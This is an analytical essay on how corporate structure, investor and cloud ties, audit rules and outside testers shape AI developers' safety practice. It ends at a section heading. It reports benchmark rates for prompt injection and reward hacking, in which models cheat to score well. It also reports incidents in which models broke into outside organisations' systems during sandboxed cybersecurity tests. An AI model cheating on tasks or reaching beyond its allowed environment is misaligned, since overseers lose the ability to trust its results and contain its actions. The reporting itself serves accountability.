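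xAI's history is more awkward for the theory. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status 13 months later. According to the institute, xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court in May 2025. A legal form that a company can drop so easily can hardly restrain it when safety becomes expensive.

Promises to pause are perhaps the best test, because governance is supposed to matter most when a commitment becomes hard to keep. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had special governance structures, had weakened or abandoned their promises, as had Google DeepMind and Meta, which had no such structures. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation may have prevented worse, but the scores don't show that they did.

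Internal oversight also varies between companies. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25 per cent for mentioning something similar. The other eight, including OpenAI, got zero. The institute's reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

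Hiring may explain more of the difference in safety practice than legal form does. A company that says it exists to make AI safe attracts people who want to work on safety, and they can press for more testing from within. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only companies to avoid an F for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The highest grade was a D+, and reviewers thought none of the three had an adequate plan. The reviewers gave credit mainly for published research and support for outside researchers, both of which depend on having staff who want to work on safety.

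Google DeepMind is less of an exception in this group than it seems, because DeepMind was an independent start-up until Google bought it in 2014. xAI is again a counterexample. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years, and it had a benevolent charter, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

The argument here may also be circular. Safety researchers produce the papers and evaluations that earn points on the index, so a company that hires them will score higher whether or not they influence what it releases.

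### Founders in control

A founder who controls a company can ignore shareholders who want faster releases, but can also ignore the safety staff. For example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX.

Reviewers noted that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that xAI's doesn't specify who decides. One might expect this where a founder has the last word, but the reviewers also complained of unclear authority at Google DeepMind.

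Between the two editions of the index, Meta's score rose by 0.22 points and xAI's fell by 0.52, although each company's founder stayed in charge. Reviewers linked Meta's changing attitude to a reshuffle among its leaders. If that is right, who holds power and what they currently think may matter more than how concentrated the power is.

### Open weights and home country

Open-weight release could raise or lower a developer's investment in safety. Because the developer cannot take the weights back, it has a reason to test more before release. But users can remove many safeguards, so the developer may see little point in building them.

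Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, average 0.64 in the 2026 index, while the other five companies average 1.78. The four are also the only ones of the nine based outside the United States, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of openness from that of nationality.

Tests of the models themselves provide a little evidence about how developers compare. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on leading models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 94.3 per cent of the time. Nvidia is American and extremely profitable, so neither being Chinese nor lacking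 money explains its result. Differences in the models' size or age still might.

A company that publishes its models' weights can still be secretive in other ways. Exame reports that DeepSeek and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, scored poorly for transparency. But outside researchers can study open-weight models in ways that closed developers rarely allow, and DeepSeek has also released versions of its models from partway through training.

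National law is the most obvious way for a developer's home country to affect its safety practice. China requires security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, and can fine companies that break the rules up to 5 per cent of their turnover. But none of its binding national rules explicitly covers the extreme risks that safety frameworks address. Z.ai and Alibaba accordingly both got an F for risk assessment.

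The Chinese developers got a C− for current harms, the area that relies most on safety benchmarks and documented incidents, which put them one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. The gap between American and Chinese developers is therefore smaller when reviewers look at how models behave than when they look for published policies. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation.

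Europe has some of the strictest AI laws, yet Mistral came last and had not published a safety framework. The American companies' scores differ by as much as 2 points, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

### One company, several verdicts

A company's standing can depend heavily on what is measured. IBM leads the transparency index by a wide margin, perhaps because its business customers want to know what is in the products they buy. But Wang and colleagues gave it zero for protecting model weights from theft, because they found no public evidence of such protection. Ten other companies, including Meta, also got zero. Wang and colleagues concede that secrecy about security can be legitimate, and that the promise to protect weights fits some signatories poorly because not all of them develop their own models.

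Anthropic got the highest grade for information sharing in the institute's index, a B+, but ranked in the middle of the transparency index. The institute rewards companies for publishing the instructions they give their models and for talking openly about extreme risks. The transparency index has more questions about training data, computing power and effects on society, and Anthropic and its main rivals disclose less about these.

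Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the institute's index, but Meta was slightly ahead in SaferAI's 2025 ratings of company policies, with 22 per cent to Google DeepMind's 20. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few firm commitments. The institute's broader index counts that research, which a rating of written promises leaves out.

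Models from the same company can also behave very differently. On Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a single grade for Google would hide both results.

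xAI is the company on which the studies agree most. It had one of the two lowest transparency scores and an F in the institute's index, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's reward-hacking tests.

### Capability as a rival explanation

The features in the table tend to occur together. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are both American, keep the weights of their main models private and have a public mission. They are also not independent cases, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. With nine companies and half a dozen features, at least one feature is likely to match the ranking by chance.

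They also had the most capable models, which may explain their scores better than the kind of company they are. Ranking the nine companies by their best model on Epoch AI's index in August 2026 gives an order fairly similar to the safety ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second on both lists, and Mistral comes last.

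A company at the frontier has more reason to test for dangerous capabilities, because its models are more likely to have them. It also attracts more scrutiny, can afford more staff and, as in Armstrong's model, may be far enough ahead to take more precautions. Any of these would produce high safety scores for leading companies, whatever their size or legal form. Safety research could also help put a company in the lead, if it helps the company build better models or recruit better engineers.

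Capability does not fully explain the differences in safety scores. Alibaba and DeepSeek had stronger models than Meta on Epoch AI's index but scored lower on safety, and xAI was almost level with Google DeepMind in capability but had about a third of its safety score.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less to industry-wide incentives. The wide gaps between otherwise similar companies fit that view, but it doesn't explain why their choices differ. Researchers would learn more from companies with unusual combinations of mission, commercial business and model quality, but the institute's index omits two of them. Safe Superintelligence has a safety mission and no large commercial business, while Moonshot was among the top three developers in August, ranked by their best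 model, but has no comparable mission.

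## Investors, cloud providers and chip makers behind the developers

Several of the developers compared in the previous section own shares in each other, rent computing power to each other or sell each other's models. These ties could change how hard they compete, and therefore how much they invest in safety, even if the number of developers stays the same.

### Who owns and supplies whom

OpenAI got most of its early money and computing power from Microsoft. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, but gained more freedom to use other suppliers. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032 and became free to pursue AGI on its own. By September 2026 its stake had fallen to 24 per cent, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones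 de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue that quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this is more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

Amazon and Google likewise own shares in Anthropic and sell AI models that compete with its Claude. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). None of these shares carry votes. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, although an ownership cap currently prevents this. Both companies also sell Claude through their clouds, as Microsoft does, and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first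 nine months of 2026. In 2025, the fee was roughly 16 cents per dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The table shows the main ties between companies that build competing models. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, also in Hindustan Times, is the source for Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft.

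| Supplier | Developer | Supplier's stake in the developer | What the developer has agreed to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 24% | $250 billion on Azure, added in October 2025 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
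| Microsoft | Anthropic | Small | At least $44.9 billion |

Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers and has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. It also committed $10 billion to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and joined Microsoft, Google and several chip companies in buying another $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. Buying Hugging Face gives Nvidia the platform where many of its customers publish open-weight models. Nvidia also publishes open-weight models of its own.

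### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers or in their revenue. They had also obtained some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be the exclusive supplier, though these varied by partnership. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, and the partners exchanged technical and business information that other companies could not get.

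The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, and harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The terms have since loosened. OpenAI, for example, can now buy computing power from other cloud providers, although Infobae reports that it must keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

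Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked more narrowly whether any of the partnerships was a merger it could investigate. In 2024, it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's British business was too small, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never controlled it. The CMA stressed that this finding did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

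Neither authority found that a cloud company controlled a developer, but a cloud company can influence a developer without controlling it. Anthropic writes in its prospectus, the document a company gives to investors before selling shares, that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms. It adds that they might favour their own models or give computing power to other developers they have invested in. According to Lichtenberg, the former FTC chair Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry, said in the week Anthropic listed that such stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

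### The cost of staying at the frontier

A young company cannot pay for frontier models from its profits, so it has to convince investors and lenders that it will grow. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, its revenue over the next year would be slightly less than the payments due.

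Most of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors slower growth could make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. A developer in this position has a strong reason to release models that bring in more customers.

The pressure is less immediate than these figures suggest. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. Together, these sums are more than three times its commitments for the next year. It could easily afford to postpone its next model by six weeks, as it did at the end of November. A slowdown of several years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power it had ordered expecting rapid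 growth.

This could explain why developers have been willing to pause for weeks but have mostly asked for a common rule for longer delays, though fear of losing to rivals would produce the same pattern. Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents suggests that a company's finances also affect safety, but nobody has shown that an AI developer cut its safety work because it was short of cash.

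Anthropic's growth plans may matter more for safety than how much money it has. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration statement, thezvi concludes that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also acknowledges in the statement that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors are therefore funding progress that Anthropic itself says it may be unable to make safe.

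### Stock-market listings

A stock market listing exposes a developer to shareholders who can compare its quarterly results with its rivals'. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after selling shares at $83 each, above its initial price range. At that price it was worth between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on whether employees' options and similar rights are counted.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its registration statement to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Some are ordinary business risks, but Anthropic also describes AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, according to the filing, a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than any insurance Anthropic can get would cover. Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at any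 frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. This resembles the shared hazard in Gan's model, except that the damage comes through politics and reputation.

These warnings are weak evidence of how careful Anthropic will be. Companies that sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, partly because it protects them from lawsuits. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But five weeks later, it postponed training its next model without waiting for anyone else.

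Public shareholders have limited control over Anthropic. Its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the day its shares were listed, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

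Shareholders can still apply pressure by selling. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and shares less attractive as pay for engineers. The founders also have a personal interest in the price because they must wait up to a year to sell their own shares. So far, investors do not seem to mind Anthropic's caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public-benefit status might put some investors off, but the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They rose again when Anthropic announced its delay.

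A few weeks of rising prices is an easy test compared with a quarter in which Anthropic loses customers because it held back a model and a rival did not. As of December 2026, Anthropic has not yet reported a quarter as a listed company.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but in September Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as calling this an "ill-advised moment" to do so, given the concerns about safety. Altman said OpenAI must sometimes be free to act against the apparent interests of its business and shareholders to fulfil its mission. This suggests that he, at least, expects a listing to make restraint harder.

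Safety was probably not the only reason. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when markets were unsettled and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after its listing. Staying private also does not free OpenAI from investors. In early November, it was trying to complete a funding round of around $30 billion before Anthropic listed, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company could go public in 2027.

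### Owning part of a rival

A company that owns part of a competitor gains less from beating it. Suppose Google could spend $95 million to bring a release forward, which would earn it an extra $100 million and reduce Anthropic's profits by $80 million. Without a stake in Anthropic, Google would gain $5 million and go ahead. With a 13.4 per cent stake, it would also bear $10.7 million of Anthropic's loss, leaving it $5.7 million worse off, so it should wait.

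In a related situation, which economists call common ownership, the same investor owns shares in several competitors. In this example, a fund with 5 per cent of both companies would gain $250,000 from its Google shares and lose $4 million from its Anthropic shares, so it would prefer Google to wait. The fund also has a financial reason to care about shared dangers, because a disaster at one developer would reduce the value of its shares in the others, but it would still not count the harm to people who own no shares.

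Common ownership in AI is growing. Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. If it joins, index funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy Anthropic shares, and these funds already own Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Researchers disagree about whether common owners weaken competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that common ownership made American airline tickets 3 to 7 per cent more expensive. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no effect. It is also unclear how a fund with a few per cent of the shares would persuade managers to compete less.

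A direct stake in a rival is simpler, because Google's own managers can see what it is worth to them. Armstrong's model suggests how much the stake might matter for safety. If Google receives 13.4 per cent of the prize when Anthropic wins, Google's enmity falls from 1 to 0.866. When Anthropic is ahead, it can then take about 15 per cent more precautions before Google finds it worthwhile to overtake. When Google is ahead, nothing changes, because Anthropic owns no part of Google. In a race between only these two developers, with the capability range set to 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to about 64 per cent.

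Even this small effect may be an overestimate, because Google has much more to gain from its own success than from Anthropic's. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about 4 per cent of its parent company's market value just before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would therefore cost Google's parent about 0.4 per cent of its own value. Consistent with this, Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks before Anthropic's listing, when it stood to lose most from making Claude look inferior.

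### Safety conditions or pressure to grow

A company that rents out scarce computing power could require safety measures from its customers, such as an outside evaluation before a large training run. These requirements would also cover developers that no regulator currently supervises. However, the reported terms of the contracts above concern money and capacity, and the suppliers have more obvious reasons to want growth than to impose safety conditions.

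Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable, according to Lichtenberg. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has guaranteed about $29 billion of debt for a venture that leases such chips to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. If a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay, Broadcom could owe the money. Nvidia might not care which developer came first, but it would sell fewer chips if the whole industry slowed down.

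Some suppliers also depend too heavily on a developer to credibly threaten to cut it off. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributes around 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September. If Microsoft stopped supplying OpenAI over a safety dispute, it would badly damage its own business.

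Companies sometimes cut off customers for competitive reasons. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). In 2025, Anthropic had sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Both suppliers objected to who owned, or might soon own, the customer, not to how the customer used AI. But the cases show that a supplier can act within weeks or months, faster than most regulators.

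### Restraint on a competitor's computers

Renting chips from competitors adds an expense to restraint, because a developer may have to pay for chips it isn't using. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon an agreed minimum "regardless of actual usage", and it expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If it left SpaceX's chips idle for six weeks, it would still owe about $4.3 billion. It would probably use them to serve customers or for safety research instead, so a pause in training would waste less than that. Anthropic could also lose capacity if a supplier kept more of it for its own models.

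On the other hand, a cloud company is well placed to check whether a developer has slowed down. It knows how many chips the developer is renting and could probably detect a large training run from how heavily the developer uses them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can stop together more easily when they can see each other clearly, so under an agreement to limit training, cloud companies could be asked to confirm that each customer had kept to the limit.

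Google can see part of what Anthropic does on its chips, but Anthropic cannot see Google's training. Anthropic also spreads its work over at least four large suppliers, so none of them sees all of it. A supplier that competes with its customer also has a reason to misuse what it learns.

An earlier, smaller version of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Such a clause could let a supplier punish a developer for breaking a safety agreement, but it would also let SpaceX withdraw computing power because Claude was outperforming its own model, Grok. A cloud company that builds no frontier models would be a more credible enforcer, as would a data-centre owner acting on a regulator's instructions.

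### How many competitors there really are

The ties have not noticeably reduced competition for customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models alongside Claude, developers cut their prices in November, and different developers have continued to take the lead in capability. A stake of 13 or 14 per cent gives a large firm only a slight reason to compete less hard, and the founders who control Anthropic have no comparable stake in a rival.

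The ties may even have increased the number of serious competitors. Amazon and Google invested about $41 billion in Anthropic before it listed, and Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early growth. Without this money, both start-ups might have stayed too small to train frontier models, leaving the large firms with fewer rivals. In Gan's model, a third racing developer raises the chance of catastrophe far more than Google's stake in Anthropic lowers it in Armstrong's model.

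AI developers are less independent of one another than they seem, because many rely on the same suppliers of computing power. The four suppliers to Anthropic in the table account for roughly $400 billion of its commitments, a little under half of the total, and most competing developers also use Nvidia's chips. A fault in a widely used cloud or chip could affect several developers at once. Even if every developer wanted a lasting slowdown, it would require these suppliers to cooperate, or at least accept lower sales.

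## Consultancies, auditors and outside testers

Many of the firms that are supposed to judge AI developers, or advise others about them, also do business with them. Consultancies install AI models for companies and governments and advise on the risks. Some of the largest also sell audits, and new laws and promises will soon require audits of developers. A smaller group of specialists tests the models. All of them can help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones, but their judgement is less reliable if an unwelcome finding would lose them money or access.

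### Installing models and advising on the risks

Several large consultancies have made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its 470,000 employees. In December, Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 people on Claude, days after announcing an agreement with OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI announced alliances with Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey to bring its AI agents into large organisations. BCG had been working with Anthropic since 2023.

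Alliances with consultancies bring developers revenue, which helps them pay for the computing power they have ordered. They also spread models to organisations that might have waited, so a fault in one model can affect more people. Their effect on the race between developers is harder to predict. A consultancy that works with several developers can move a client from one model to another fairly easily, which makes an early lead less valuable, but one that has trained 30,000 people on a single developer's product has a reason to keep selling it.

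Consultancies can also pass customers' safety demands back to developers. A single hospital has little influence over OpenAI, but a consultancy that hears the same complaint from 50 clients can threaten to recommend another model to all of them. Those complaints will mostly be about faults that hurt the client, such as leaked data and wrong answers, so this pressure probably does little to reduce the safety externality.

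An adviser's own interests can also bias its advice. Suppose a bank asks a consultancy whether an AI agent is safe enough to approve loans. If the consultancy would earn $500,000 for the review and $10 million for installing the agent, it has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable.

Weak checking embarrassed Deloitte's Australian firm in 2025. The Australian government had paid it A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded part of the fee. The Associated Press reported this in the same week that Deloitte announced its Claude agreement. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

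One bad report is weak evidence of how often this happens. But an outsider could find the errors only because the government had published the report, and many audits of AI developers may never become public in full.

### What the new rules ask of auditors

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill (SB 315), according to the Daily Herald, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

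The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on site. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

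Auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, but they are not legally required to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The median framework scored only 18 per cent in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, so a developer could pass its audit by following a weak policy. The penalties are also small: at its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

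From January 2029, a California law bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

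An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards. Those standards already restrict what accountants can sell to a client they certify, but the law leaves much of the supervision of the largest audit firms to the accounting profession and its licensing board.

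Signatories of the White House Accord promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors should test, names no auditors and imposes no penalties.

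| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody under this law, which only regulates auditors | Six companies, voluntarily |
| When it starts | January 2028 | January 2029 | Auditor due by the end of 2026 |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The audited company | The company |
| Rule on conflicts | No financial interest on either side | No financial, business or job tie that would impair independence | "Independent", without a definition |
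| Who gets the report | The public, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |

The signatories later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They can therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to set the standards they will be audited against.

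It is also unclear which firms would count as independent. A consultancy that is paid to install Claude has a business relationship with Anthropic, so California's rule could exclude it from auditing Anthropic. The Illinois law forbids only a "financial interest", a term its definitions do not cover. It does not expressly stop auditors from checking systems they helped to design.

The Accord is already creating work for the large accounting firms. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which EY published among its audit services, advises company boards on overseeing AI. One of its four authors is a partner in risk consulting. General advice is not in itself a conflict of interest, but EY could later be asked to audit arrangements it had recommended.

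Smaller audit firms want stricter rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Both firms could gain customers from such rules, but research on other kinds of inspection supports their concern.

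The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further than either state. The federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026), but developers would still hire their auditors.

### Who pays the testers, and what they can see

Auditors mainly check a company's procedures, while specialist testers examine what a model can do and how it behaves. METR measures how well models complete long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Irregular tests how useful a model would be in a cyberattack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, covers several of these dangers.

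Outside testers get their money in different ways. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. Irregular is a start-up, founded in 2023, that earns millions of dollars a year. It raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, whose models Irregular tests.

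Most of these organisations are tiny compared with the companies they test. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as mostly nonprofits that are still getting established. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, but when the article was published, nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money".

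Donations can replace a tester's fees from developers, but the tester still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. A developer that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time. Government testers have the same weakness if developers can choose whether to give them access.

The developer's own employees can also tell testers what to look for, but they may be afraid to. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to documents, which would help, but documents rarely show what their writers were worried about.

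### One faulty test, four developers

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed in September that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had looked separate, were part of one problem. The models were supposed to be in a simulation cut off from the internet, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

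| Developer | When the public learned | Outside organisations affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of July | 3 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 1 | Its own announcement |
| Meta | 5 August | 1 | A press report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | 18 September | 3 | A press report, which Google confirmed |

Anthropic and OpenAI described the mistake as a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* also links Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack took place in July, about two months after the tests described here.

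Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test is evidence of how a supplier was managed. Anthropic and Meta both held something back that summer after their incidents, but the incidents were not independent warnings about each company's models. The models still damaged the isolation that testers rely on, and a better-behaved model might have noticed sooner that its targets were real. Google says its model stopped in all three cases.

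Sharing a tester affects how failures cluster more than how many there are. Suppose each tester independently has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in a round of tests. If four developers use four different testers, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19 per cent, but the chance that all four are affected is less than one in 100,000. If they all use the same tester and the mistake is in a set-up used for all four, both chances are 5 per cent. Similarly, a danger that a shared tester overlooks could get past all four developers.

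One advantage of a shared tester is that it can warn everyone and fix the problem everywhere. Irregular told the developers in late July and said it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. But the public found out up to seven weeks later, and two of the four developers confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out. Google told the affected companies but saw no need for a public statement because the model had caused them no damage.

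Without those reports, a count of public incidents would have made Google look safer than Anthropic. The Illinois law would probably not have changed this. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition covers deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and nothing in the accounts suggests that these cases qualified.

Such failures may have causes other than private funding. In August, OpenAI also described an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The institute does not depend on fees, but it still has to contain models that are very good at getting into computer systems.

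Few rules currently apply to testers. California's law covers audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably doesn't cover a cybersecurity test that a developer orders on its own initiative.

### What inspectors do when the inspected pay

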